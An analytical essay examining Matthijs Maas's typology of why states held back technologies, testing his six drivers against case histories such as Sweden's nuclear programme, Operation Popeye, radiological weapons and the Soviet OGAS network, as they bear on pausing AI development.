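# Maas's typology of why states and societies have held back technologies

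## What Maas collected and how the six drivers group it

Technological restraint means choosing not to build a technology, or building it and choosing not to use it. History offers many apparent examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, and a Soviet committee stopped a national computer network that might have become an early internet. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy thought no shield would protect people from the most dangerous coming technologies, and that the only realistic course was to limit their development. These examples bear on the question he raised of whether anyone could do that.

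Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance at the Institute for Law & AI, has collected historical cases of technologies that were delayed or never arrived, and has examined the reasons for each. He presents the collection as an unfinished survey and does not claim it shows that restraining AI would be desirable or easy.

Maas disputes the belief that competition makes powerful technologies inevitable. He sets out the case for it in *Paths Untaken* (2022), on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. On this view, no state or company will hold back alone, because the technology promises military and economic advantage, and because careless developers will continue even if a careful one stops. Rivals won't hold back together either, because they would have to negotiate, monitor and enforce a worldwide ban on something that changes fast and has both civilian and military uses. Maas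 does not deny these pressures, but he replies that people have often thought a technology inevitable and been wrong, because it was delayed, abandoned or never built.

Maas had earlier studied a narrower version of the problem in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), which drew three lessons from a single precedent, nuclear weapons. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them. The second is that organised communities of experts can start arms control. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems produce in ordinary operation, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. That article was about agreements between states, whereas the later project covers many technologies and includes cases where the reasons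 for stopping were domestic.

### Restraint and delay

Maas defines restraint as a decision to "withhold indefinitely from the development, or at least deployment" of a technology. This excludes technologies that nobody thought of, since no one decided against them, and pauses with an end date, since they aren't indefinite. It includes technologies that engineers built and governments then shelved.

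Delay is a looser idea: a technology is delayed if it arrived later than it could have, for whatever reason. Maas gives no such definition, but his examples require this wider sense. The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving cloth for some five thousand years, though nobody had been holding it back.

Delaying a technology and withholding it can overlap. Maas lists a firearms ban of about 250 years under Japan's Tokugawa shogunate as a delay, but it was also a government's decision to withhold. "Indefinitely" is best read as describing the decision-maker's intention, because a ban with no end date that later collapses will look like a long delay in hindsight.

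Maas also sorts cases by who decided. Restraint is unilateral when one state or organisation decides alone, and coordinated when several agree, for example by treaty. In online comments posted as MMMaas, he adds another class, restraint imposed by outsiders, but gives no example there. Export controls that keep nuclear materials from a would-be nuclear state seem to qualify, though they fit his definition awkwardly because the state that goes without the technology did not make the decision.

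### The longlist and the texts around it

Maas's longlist is a database of about 160 candidate cases. He describes its scope as delay, restraint and "post-development abandonment", which is wider than restraint as he defines it. He rates each case on how strong the restraint was and on how far the case transfers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. A case could rate high on the first and low on the second if, for example, a state gave up a weapon completely and permanently for reasons that have no counterpart in AI. Maas calls the ratings subjective and warns that many of the cases "need much further analysis", so the entries are leads rather than confirmed instances.

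It is also not always clear what counts as one case. The 2022 essay refers to dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states voluntarily cancelled, and says that most of the roughly 31 to 38 programmes "undertaken or considered" were abandoned. *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas's 2023 literature review, gives a finer breakdown: ten states acquired nuclear weapons, seven ran a programme and dropped it, and for another 14 to 23 there is evidence of a considered decision not to turn their nuclear infrastructure to weapons. So most of the "cancelled programmes" were decisions not to start. These still count as restraint under his definition, but deciding not to start a programme is different from ending one that already has a budget and staff.

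Maas never gathered the work into one finished statement. The essay came out on 9 August 2022, as part of a debate on the law and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. He presented the argument on 25 April 2023 in *Pausing AI?* (2023), an online seminar at Chalmers, a Swedish technical university. The philosopher John Danaher interviewed him about the case studies in *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023), a 6 June episode of Danaher's podcast, Philosophical Disquisitions. The episode notes still describe the longlist as "incomplete".

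The literature review followed in November 2023. Restraint takes up only three entries in its long catalogue of historical lessons, and Maas files each under a different heading:

- Under the spread of technologies, he names indirect regulation, public opposition and historical contingency as causes of delay or restraint. His examples are weapon systems, nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and genetically modified crops.
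- Under successful ways of shaping technology policy, he credits protest and public pressure with a likely part in slowing or ending several technologies, among them nuclear power and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer.
- Under successful uses of governance tools, he lists treaty commitments, institutional infighting and bureaucratic politics, which helped to cancel a range of weapons.

Infighting fits oddly under the last heading, because a quarrel between agencies may stop a weapon even if nobody involved was trying to govern the technology. Neither cost nor moral objection appears in any of the three entries.

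Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which is free to read, shares this outlook. The abstract published by his institute, LawAI, states that AI's trajectory "is not preordained". *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) describes the book as a study of how AI changes society and disrupts law, and how overlapping international institutions can cope. Restraint is not its subject, and none of the seven chapter titles listed by the bookseller Jongbloed mentions it. The review also reports a sixfold scheme in the book, which classifies the kinds of problem that give governments grounds to regulate AI, such as ethical challenges and security threats. This scheme is different from the six drivers, which are reasons for giving a technology up.

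In his newsletter, criticalmaas, Maas picks out a footnote from the book on whether the Soviet Union would have built a thermonuclear bomb even if the United States had not. He notes that the Soviet design seems to have rested on independent breakthroughs, unlike the earlier Soviet fission bomb. If so, American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet Union from building one, which would support the belief Maas set out to dispute.

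### Two lists in the 2022 essay

The essay is still the fullest account of causes, and it contains two lists that work differently. The first sorts cases of delay by cause. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay gives six, with the caution that they only "seemingly" explain the cases:

- Nobody saw the opportunity, as with the flying shuttle.
- Inventors and investors were unsure of the law. Mechanised sawmills went unpursued in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
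- Local culture favoured something else. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then lost ground as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. (Weak batteries are an obvious rival explanation.)
- A government imposed a policy from above, as with the Tokugawa firearms ban.
- Politicians or officials fought among themselves. Maas puts delays to India's nuclear weapons and to the early Soviet long-range missile force down to this.
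- Earlier technological choices had already drawn money and attention elsewhere. AI based on neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, may have lost decades because early funding and hardware favoured programs built on explicit symbols and rules.

The second list covers technologies that someone deliberately abandoned or declined to pursue. Maas says the reasons varied, but he arranges the list by technology, and only three of its ten entries state a reason. Concern over risks and treaty commitments led the United States to pass over a range of exotic nuclear delivery systems and space-based missile defences. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The third entry pairs French hovertrains, abandoned because of conflicts of interest within the state elite, with nuclear-powered aircraft, abandoned because of risk and cost. The other entries mostly record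 that a project stopped. For instance, Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb never got past the design stage, and Maas does not say why.

Maas partly fills this gap later in the essay, where he discusses how hard it is to recover motives. In some cases, he writes, decision-makers thought that the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others the cause was political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. He sees genuine normative concern in only "a few cases", and he includes potential risks, treaty commitments, international standing and public pressure under that heading. By his account, the motives that advocates of restraint would most like to find are the rarer ones, which is easy to miss when a classification lists all the reasons side by side.

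### The six drivers

These reasons can be grouped under six drivers, where a driver is any reason or pressure that helped cause a case of delay or restraint. Maas does not list the six together in the essay or the literature review, and the abstract of the Chalmers seminar mentions no drivers. The grouping combines reasons from across his writings, and the definitions below are fitted to his examples.

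- Security: decision-makers fear that the technology would leave them, or everyone, less safe, through accident, escalation or a rival's response.
- Ethics: people with a say in the matter judge that building or using the technology would be wrong, even if it would pay.
- Law: a treaty or a domestic rule stands in the way, or people believe that one does.
- Economics: the technology costs too much for what it seems likely to deliver, or something else already does the job.
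- Public pressure: people outside the deciding body, such as protesters or voters, push against the technology.
- Bureaucratic politics: officials, agencies or factions pursue their own interests, and the technology loses out.

| Reason Maas gives | Example he attaches | Driver | Did anyone decide to hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperceived opportunity | Flying shuttle | None | No |
| Uncertainty about the law | English sawmills | Law | Only individual inventors and investors |
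| Cultural preference | Electric cars | Public pressure, loosely | No, buyers chose a rival product |
| Government policy | Tokugawa firearms ban | Depends on the government's motive | Yes |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | Indian nuclear weapons, early Soviet missiles | Bureaucratic politics | Not necessarily |
| Earlier technological choices | Neural networks | None | No |
| Concern over risks | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Security | Yes |
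| Treaty commitments | Weather control | Law | Yes |
| Cost, or doubt that it would work | Nuclear-powered aircraft (cost) | Economics | Yes |
| Redundancy | None | Economics | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest in the state elite | French hovertrains | Bureaucratic politics | Yes |
| Protest and public opposition | Nuclear power, modified crops | Public pressure | Often |
| Moral concern | None | Ethics | Yes |
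| International standing | None | Ethics, loosely | Yes |
| Political instability | None | Bureaucratic politics, loosely | Not necessarily |
| Diplomatic haggling | None | No clear fit | Not necessarily |

Two of the six reasons for delay do not fit any driver. The flying shuttle does not meet Maas's definition, whose first word is "decision", because nobody can decide to withhold a technology that nobody has imagined. The neural network case does not meet it either. Funders backed symbolic AI because they thought it would work, and the neglect of the alternative was a side effect. MMMaas also concedes in another comment that this was "not a permanent lockin really", so the delay was not indefinite. Both are good examples of delay, but the essay introduces its delays as part of "a long list of candidate cases of technological restraint", and a reader who takes that phrase at face value will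 overcount the cases of restraint.

The second list also includes an item that doesn't fit. Among the deliberate abandonments, Maas counts biological weapons programmes that were "slowed or limited in their efficacy". According to his own literature review, several of these, including those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, lacked the hands-on knowledge and organisation to turn published science into working weapons. They were still trying to build the weapons, so they are poor examples of restraint.

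Government policy fits poorly among the drivers for a different reason: it describes the means of holding back a technology but not the motive. A ruler might ban firearms out of fear of revolt, distaste for the weapon or a desire to protect a warrior class, and each motive would point to a different driver.

Ethics has the least support of the six drivers. No entry in either of the essay's lists gives moral objection as the cause. Its support comes from general remarks, chiefly the line about normative concerns and a passing mention of "moral or risk" concerns as a reason states have held back. International standing only partly belongs with ethics, since a government may care about its reputation without sharing the moral view behind it. Law and bureaucratic politics have much stronger support, since the essay gives named examples and both appear again in the review.

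More than one driver can apply to the same technology. Nuclear-powered aircraft appear twice in the table because Maas blames both risk and cost, and he does not say whether either would have been enough alone.

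## Six historical cases and what drove them

Maas's entries are each a line or less, too short to show whether one driver alone could have stopped a technology. Longer histories exist for Sweden's nuclear weapons programme, American rainmaking in Vietnam, radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a belt of copper needles in orbit and a Soviet computer network. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas gives a reason for only two of these, the rainmaking and the aircraft.

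A driver is decisive here if the technology would probably have gone ahead without it, and contributing if it only added to the pressure against the technology. A decisive driver is not always sufficient on its own.

### Sweden's nuclear weapons

Sweden here represents the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that Maas counts. It is a good test case because historians have many of its files and, unlike many of the other states, it had reactors, staff and a budget to give up.

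Swedish commanders wanted small nuclear weapons to deter or fight an invasion. In *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, the historian Jonter (2019) describes a plan for 100 of them, using plutonium from the civilian power programme's reactors. Sweden chose heavy-water reactors because they run on natural uranium, which it could mine at home. In *Sweden and the Bomb*, an earlier study of declassified files, Jonter (2001) found that the defence research agency, FOA, knew enough by 1955 to begin preparing for production.

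Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, favoured the bomb at first. His party split over it, and in February 1956 he persuaded the party board to put off a decision. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, left the meeting in protest. In 1958 parliament agreed to fund only "protection research", meaning work on defending the country against a nuclear attack. Jonter thinks the label was largely a way to escape criticism. FOA went on studying costs and plutonium production, and a few times exceeded the government's limits.

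The programme effectively ended with the 1966 budget. FOA had asked for six million kronor to prepare for possible production, but the government gave it three million for other defence research. When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, it confirmed a decision that was already two years old. Supply agreements had limited the programme earlier, though. American nuclear supplies came under agreements that ruled out military use, so once planners leaned towards running the new Marviken reactor on American enriched uranium, they could no longer count on the reactor for weapons.

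Historians disagree about whether Sweden could have afforded nuclear weapons. Cole (1996) argues in *Atomic Bombast* that the country could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear force all at once. But a military working group calculated in 1962 that 100 weapons would take between 2.7 and 5% of the defence budget, depending on the schedule, and would not require significant cuts elsewhere. The group wanted the bomb, so its figures may be low. Even at double the price, the programme would have taken about a tenth of the defence budget, which would have been painful but possible.

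The bomb relied on the civilian programme, and the costs of that programme changed when the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium. Light-water reactors became cheaper to run than heavy-water ones, but they were much less suitable for making weapons material, so a Swedish bomb would now have needed its own reactor. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the American atomic energy commission, told a Swedish scientist in 1963 that the price had no political motive, but Jonter treats it as a deliberate policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. The armed services were also losing interest, because the army and navy expected the air force to take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared losing funds for its new fighter.

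Sweden had two security reasons not to build the bomb. The Soviet Union warned it that there was no such thing as a neutral deterrent, and Swedish leaders came to think that nuclear weapons would make the country a more likely target, as Erlander told his foreign minister in 1961. Commanders also came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden anyway. In a 1960 policy document, the United States did foresee helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedes. *Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole 1994) calls the logic of relying on this protection "most astonishing".

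Meanwhile, public opinion turned against the bomb. In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported it and 36% opposed it; by 1965 the figures were 17% and 69%. Unions, churches and peace groups had campaigned against it, many on moral grounds.

Jonter attributes Sweden's change of course to a combination of public opposition, American policy and the conflict with civilian nuclear power, and doubts it would have happened without Erlander's handling of the issue. Habtom (2022), in *How Sweden almost became a nuclear-armed state*, adds technical limits. These were partly a choice, since in 1968 Sweden still lacked, among other things, a plutonium extraction plant that it had planned but not built.

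Public pressure was most likely the decisive reason. In the mid-1950s Sweden's prime minister, military command and Conservative Party all leaned towards the bomb, but opposition inside and outside the governing party forced a delay. Public pressure wasn't sufficient by itself, because weapons research continued for eight years under another name, but the delay gave the other reasons time to accumulate. Cole warns that the result was closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban. It has lasted, though, and OSW, a Polish research centre, reports no political or public support in Sweden for a national bomb.

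### Rainmaking over Vietnam

From March 1967 to July 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply routes that ran from North Vietnam through Laos to South Vietnam. Operation Popeye was meant to lengthen the monsoon so that mud and floods would slow the lorries. Crews flew about 2,600 missions, and the military never established how much extra rain they produced.

Maas says that treaties led to the end of weather modification programmes, but the last flight took place on 5 July 1972, almost five years before the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977. The convention prohibits hostile uses of such techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", so it may still allow small-scale rainmaking.

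Publicity is a more likely explanation. The columnist Jack Anderson revealed the rainmaking in 1971, and Senator Claiborne Pell pressed the Pentagon about it. On 3 July 1972, two days before the last flight, the reporter Seymour Hersh published a long account in the *New York Times*. The timing suggests that exposure was decisive but doesn't prove it, because the United States was already withdrawing from the war and the military benefit was doubtful. Critics objected to using the weather as a weapon, and some feared that rivals would copy the idea.

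Maas can be read more charitably. The same publicity led the Senate in 1973 to vote 82 to 10 for a treaty, and the convention then turned the end of one operation into an open-ended commitment, which is closer to restraint as he defines it. But *Advanced AI Governance* also lists weather modification among technologies that drew legal attention prematurely, because they took much longer to develop than people had expected. If so, the states that signed gave up very little.

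### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Planners hoped that this "death dust" would kill people or make ground impassable, and it looked easier to build than an atomic bomb. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, compares programmes in five countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Americans and Soviets both tested such weapons, but no country is known to have deployed them.

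Britain had almost lost interest in its radiological weapons programme by 1952, the year of its first nuclear test. In International Security's *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021), Bidgood says the American programme ended in about 1954 and the Soviet one in about 1958.

The three states dropped the weapons before the attempt to ban them by treaty, although Maas has written that they did so even after the attempt had failed. According to the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted their draft treaty in July 1979, some twenty years after both had ended their programmes. The draft failed partly because the old programmes were still secret, so other delegations saw little urgency in banning such weapons.

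The weapons turned out to be hard to make and not very useful. The material had to emit strong gamma rays and stay dangerous for at least several weeks but no longer than about a year. In an interview with Kaplan, also titled *Death Dust*, three of the scholars behind the book said that the American choice of material, tantalum-182, was part of the problem. Tantalum-182 had no production plant of its own, and plutonium for nuclear bombs took priority. Death dust added little once a state had nuclear or chemical weapons.

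Bureaucratic politics also played a part. American advocates won over some technical officials but not the armed services, Congress or the White House, and they lost the contest for money. Akhtar (2024), reviewing *Death dust*, stresses this in-fighting. But comparing the countries suggests that the weapon's own weaknesses mattered more. Soviet advocates, unlike the American ones, held senior posts, but their programme never got beyond prototypes. In Britain, even the promoters eventually admitted that chemical and nuclear weapons were better. Potter and colleagues are more cautious, and hold that no single theory explains all the programmes.

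Security is an awkward label for what drove this case. The United States did not know about the Soviet programme, so it felt little need to compete. The Soviet Union had good intelligence on the American programme and lost interest after that programme ended. Both countries lacked a reason to build, which is different from fearing that building would be dangerous. The only such fear on record is a Soviet concern about health and safety, which was a lesser factor.

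Moral objection does not appear among the causes. Some officials thought the weapons were horrific but inevitable, and they were wrong about the inevitability for reasons that had nothing to do with the horror.

### Nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the United States began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor inside, although the reactor never powered the engines. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that the country had spent nearly fifteen years and about a billion dollars on it, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

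The history of the nuclear-powered bomber half supports Maas's explanation that risk and cost ended the project. Kennedy argued that it was poor value for money, and by 1961 long-range missiles could reach the Soviet Union, so bombers didn't need to stay in the air. The risks were real, since a crash could have spread radioactive material over a wide area. But much of the danger had already become an engineering problem, because the crew needed heavy shielding that made the aircraft slower and less able to carry weapons. Economics would probably have ended the project even if nobody had worried about a crash.

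Politics mostly prolonged the programme. The Air Force and its allies in Congress defended it for years, so bureaucratic interests delayed the decision to stop it.

### Project West Ford

In the late 1950s, American long-distance communication depended on undersea cables and on radio signals reflected by the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. An enemy could cut the cables, and solar storms could disturb the ionosphere. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed placing a ring of hair-thin copper needles around the Earth to reflect radio signals instead.

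Astronomers protested that the needles would interfere with their observations. Some also argued that no country should alter space for everyone else. The Kennedy administration responded by promising not to launch more needles until scientists had assessed the experiment. The engineers chose an orbit from which sunlight would push most of the needles back into the atmosphere within a few years.

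The project went ahead anyway. A first launch in October 1961 failed to spread the needles, but a second in May 1963 released several hundred million of them, and engineers used the belt to send messages between California and Massachusetts. Maas lists West Ford as abandoned, and he mentions in the same entry that the needles were in orbit. The United States abandoned only the permanent system that would have followed a successful test.

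By then it had little reason to build one. The Telstar satellite had relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962, and satellites like it could carry far more than a thinning cloud of copper. The protest limited the experiment and made a second one harder to justify, but satellites would probably have ended the work even without the protest.

### OGAS, the Soviet computer network

In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed linking computers across the Soviet Union to manage the planned economy. His design had one centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other large cities and about 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. He expected the network, known as OGAS, to replace slow paper reporting and eventually paper money.

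Maas writes that a Soviet committee "pulled the plug" on OGAS, a proposed national computer network, but doesn't explain why. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, made the decision at a meeting in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the full plan. His ministry and the Central Statistical Administration each had a stake in who would control economic information, and reason to fear a network run by the other. Factory managers and ministries also benefited from being able to hide bad figures.

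The opponents had a respectable argument about cost, since Glushkov himself had warned that the network would cost more than the space and atomic programmes combined. The Politburo approved a reduced version, in which ministries built separate computer centres that mostly could not communicate with each other. Glushkov kept promoting the full network until he died in 1982, so the project ended more slowly than Maas's phrase suggests. The opponents mainly objected to who would gain power from the network, and hardly anyone in the dispute treated the technology itself as dangerous.

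### How the drivers combined

| Case | Security | Ethics | Law | Economics | Public pressure | Bureaucratic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear weapons | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing |
| Rainmaking in Vietnam | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing, after the last flight | Contributing | Decisive, on the evidence of timing | Absent |
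| Radiological weapons | Contributing, slightly | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Absent | Contributing |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Contributing | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Absent | Absent |
| Project West Ford | Absent | Contributing | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Absent |
| OGAS | Absent | Absent | Absent | Contributing | Absent | Decisive |

Economics alone was probably enough to hold back two of the six technologies, the nuclear-powered aircraft and West Ford. Rivalry between ministries comes close to explaining OGAS by itself, but it might not have stopped a cheaper plan. Economics is also the only driver present in all six cases. Even where public pressure was decisive, the people resisting that pressure were defending something of doubtful or shrinking value.

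Treaties came late. Sweden signed one two years after its programme had ended in practice, the convention covering rainmaking followed the last flight by almost five years, and the draft ban on radiological weapons took about two decades. States seem to have found it easiest to ban technologies they no longer wanted. A treaty might still help prevent states from returning to a technology they had given up. The European Leadership Network notes that no multilateral arms control agreement covers radiological weapons, and that Russia has since shown interest in a nuclear torpedo reportedly designed to maximise contamination. This is only one example, and the torpedo is not strictly a radiological weapon.

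Moral objections were not decisive in any of the six cases. They contributed in Sweden, in Vietnam and in the case of West Ford, each time through public pressure on the government from churches, senators or astronomers. In the cases debated only among officials, officers and engineers, moral objections had no visible effect on the outcome.

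## What a collection of cases can and cannot prove

Maas explains why people hold technologies back, but he also thinks they have done so more often than most people notice, and that missing this makes people too pessimistic about the future. Case histories, however good, can't settle how common restraint is, because that also depends on the cases nobody has collected.

### Why restraint may be undercounted

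In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas gives three reasons for suspecting that we undercount the technologies that were held back. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control better than weapons that nobody built. Many decisions to stop leave no public record, and if a technology is absent today, historians may have no reason to suspect that anyone considered it. Where a record does survive, later observers tend to misread it. When a government turned down a promising technology because of risk, cost or moral doubt, they assume that the technology could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to develop it.

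Maas is right to object to treating a technology as unworkable simply because someone abandoned it. If every abandoned technology is classed that way, no case could count against the belief in technological inevitability. The long secrecy around the radiological weapons programmes also gives some support to his point about missing records.

Restraint may leave few traces in the record, but so do ideas that failed because they didn't work and thousands of minor technologies that officials approved without fuss. A researcher looking for restraint may also mistake a failed project for an example of it, since an official who cancels a hopeless project has every reason to call the decision prudent. Some cases of restraint have probably gone uncounted, but Maas has no estimate of how many.

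### The missing denominator

Maas set out to survey "paths untaken", so his longlist of about 160 candidates has no matching count of technologies that people considered and then built. Without that count, nobody can work out a rate:

rate of restraint = cases of restraint ÷ (cases of restraint + cases of pursuit)

A count of 160 cases would mean that states and companies held back half the time if they faced 320 comparable opportunities, and 5% of the time if they faced 3,200.

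The problem remains even if Maas undercounted. Suppose he missed as many cases as he found. The missed cases have to be added to both the numerator and the denominator, so the rate becomes either 320 out of 480 (67%) or 320 out of 3,360 (9.5%), which are still far apart. If instead half of the original 160 cases fail closer inspection, the 5% falls to about 2.5%.

It is also hard to say what counts as an opportunity. Nuclear weapons are the best-counted cases in the collection. According to Maas's literature review, seven of the 17 states that ran programmes stopped, or 41%. Including states that only considered a programme raises the figure to between 68 and 75%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ on which states had an opportunity to hold back.

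The missing denominator does not weaken Maas's reply to people who think that powerful technologies always get built. That reply needs only one good counterexample, and Sweden comes close to being one. But he also says that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict, and better than people at the time often expected. Those claims are about rates, so they do need a denominator. At least one strong example supports the second. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, note that many observers around 1970 expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, whereas today there are nine.

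A list that includes only cases of restraint is also weak evidence about what causes restraint. It can show that moral condemnation sometimes came before restraint, but to find out whether condemnation makes restraint more likely, one also needs cases where people condemned a technology and it spread anyway. A search for restraint would miss such cases, including the crossbow. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Pope Urban II banned its use against Christians in 1097 and Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139, yet armies were using it widely by the end of the century.

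### Electric cars and Tokugawa guns

Even where a technology clearly lost out, the cause may be in dispute. Maas attributes the electric car's decline in America to buyers' tastes, including a taste for touring. One reader of the essay replied online that batteries were a much more likely cause, since they lagged behind the petrol engine until recent decades. Another thought the explanations were impossible to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand-cranking.

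The best data favour a different explanation: electric cars lost out mainly because access to electricity was limited. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) used data on more than 36,000 car models from 1895 to 1942 to study why petrol cars dominated the American market by 1910, when petrol, electric and steam cars had been equal contenders in 1900. Writing in Scientific American, they report that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance, and that they averaged about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. According to Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, the study found that electric cars might have reached 68 to 79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

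That last figure is a counterfactual estimate, so it deserves less trust than the price data. Poor infrastructure may also explain some of drivers' preferences, because touring took them away from the places where they could recharge. Either way, the case no longer fits under public pressure, where the fit was already weak. It belongs under economics or outside the six drivers, since nobody was withholding electricity in order to stop electric cars.

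A more basic problem with the Tokugawa firearms ban is that it probably wasn't a ban. The story reached English readers mainly through *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Scharre and Lamberth draw on Perrin, but they write that firearms were "never officially outlawed". In their account, the government moved gunsmiths to one city in 1607, authorised almost no orders except its own, and from 1609 paid the smiths whether or not they made guns. Production fell to at most about 300 guns a year. They still classify the episode as a successful restriction that lasted about 250 years.

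Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their findings that guns were widespread in the countryside. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 and the warrior class only 200. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect crops from boar, deer and other animals. The official rules mostly concerned who could carry swords, and were meant to distinguish warriors from everyone else.

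Japanese lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and villages decided who could be trusted with a gun. These restraints limited how people used guns, but people did not give them up. A simple explanation for the army's neglect of firearms is that Japan faced no serious foreign threat until 1853 and saw almost no fighting at home, as Scharre and Lamberth point out. They contrast Japan with England, where Henry VIII restricted guns to the well-off in 1523 but reversed the policy in 1543, when the country went to war with France.

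These two examples were already in dispute, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the other entries are wrong. Checking a random sample of the longlist would give a better estimate.

### What the abandoned technologies were worth

One way to test whether people gave up anything valuable is to estimate its value. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the estimates below for three cases investigated by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

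| Technology | Money forgone | Lives lost | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | No estimate | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion a year | 1,000–10,000 a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents shaped opinion |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion | 100,000–1 million | Ethics boards risk blame for approving a bad trial but not for blocking a good one |

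The ranges are wide, and the group is not wholly consistent. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the project, gives the cost of restricting nuclear power as sometimes tens of billions of dollars a year. Still, even the low figures are too large to dismiss these technologies as worthless.

AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially where regulators enforce them. It also finds that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. Climate scientists treated research on geoengineering as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

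The AI Impacts cases support the role of ethics and public pressure better than anything in Maas's two lists, but AI Impacts was looking for such cases. It counts a case as a "resisted temptation" only if concern about ethics, distant people or similar harms overcame the incentive to go ahead. Cases chosen that way can show that norms sometimes outweigh large incentives, but not how often.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt is about who would have received the money. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which electricity companies can't sell, and it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from an earlier vaccine. AI Impacts is unsure whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was closer to $10 billion, some of these cases look more like ordinary indifference to other people's gains than resistance to temptation.

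Nuclear power also shows that sorting cases by driver can mislead. AI Impacts says that safety regulation made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Someone classifying a cancelled reactor would see that it cost too much and choose economics, although public pressure and law had produced much of the cost. The shielding on the nuclear-powered bomber raises the same difficulty.

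### Attempts at arms control, including the failures

Scharre and Lamberth cover a narrower subject than Maas but include failures. They collected attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and explain the results by the desirability and feasibility of control. Control is desirable when a weapon seems horrible, indiscriminate or destabilising compared with its military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and only a few states need to agree.

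Their summary table has 44 entries. Six attempts failed, three were short-lived, one collapsed and three have unknown results. The other 31, or 70%, succeeded at least partly or for a time. That sounds encouraging until one remembers that it is a percentage of attempts. Scharre and Lamberth say that states usually compete over weapons without any arms control at all, so a high success rate is compatible with very little restraint overall. (The 31 also include the Tokugawa case.)

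Their comparison of nuclear and chemical weapons is more informative than the total. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet the states that have them keep them because nothing else does the same job. Most states have given up chemical weapons, even though these have some military use because they force enemy troops to fight in masks and protective gear. Horror at a weapon therefore seems to matter when the weapon is only moderately useful. This fits the six case histories, where moral objections played a small part, and suggests that ethics should be weighed against military value instead of treated as a separate driver.

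Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, and that fear of retaliation in kind does more to make states comply. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Morrow was studying violations of the laws of war, so his conclusion doesn't rule out unilateral restraint in peacetime decisions like Sweden's.

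Desirability is also hard to judge in hindsight. An analyst who knows that states gave up a weapon can easily conclude that it wasn't worth much, which is the mistake Maas warned about. To avoid it, the analyst would have to judge the weapon by what officers and officials thought of it before the decision.

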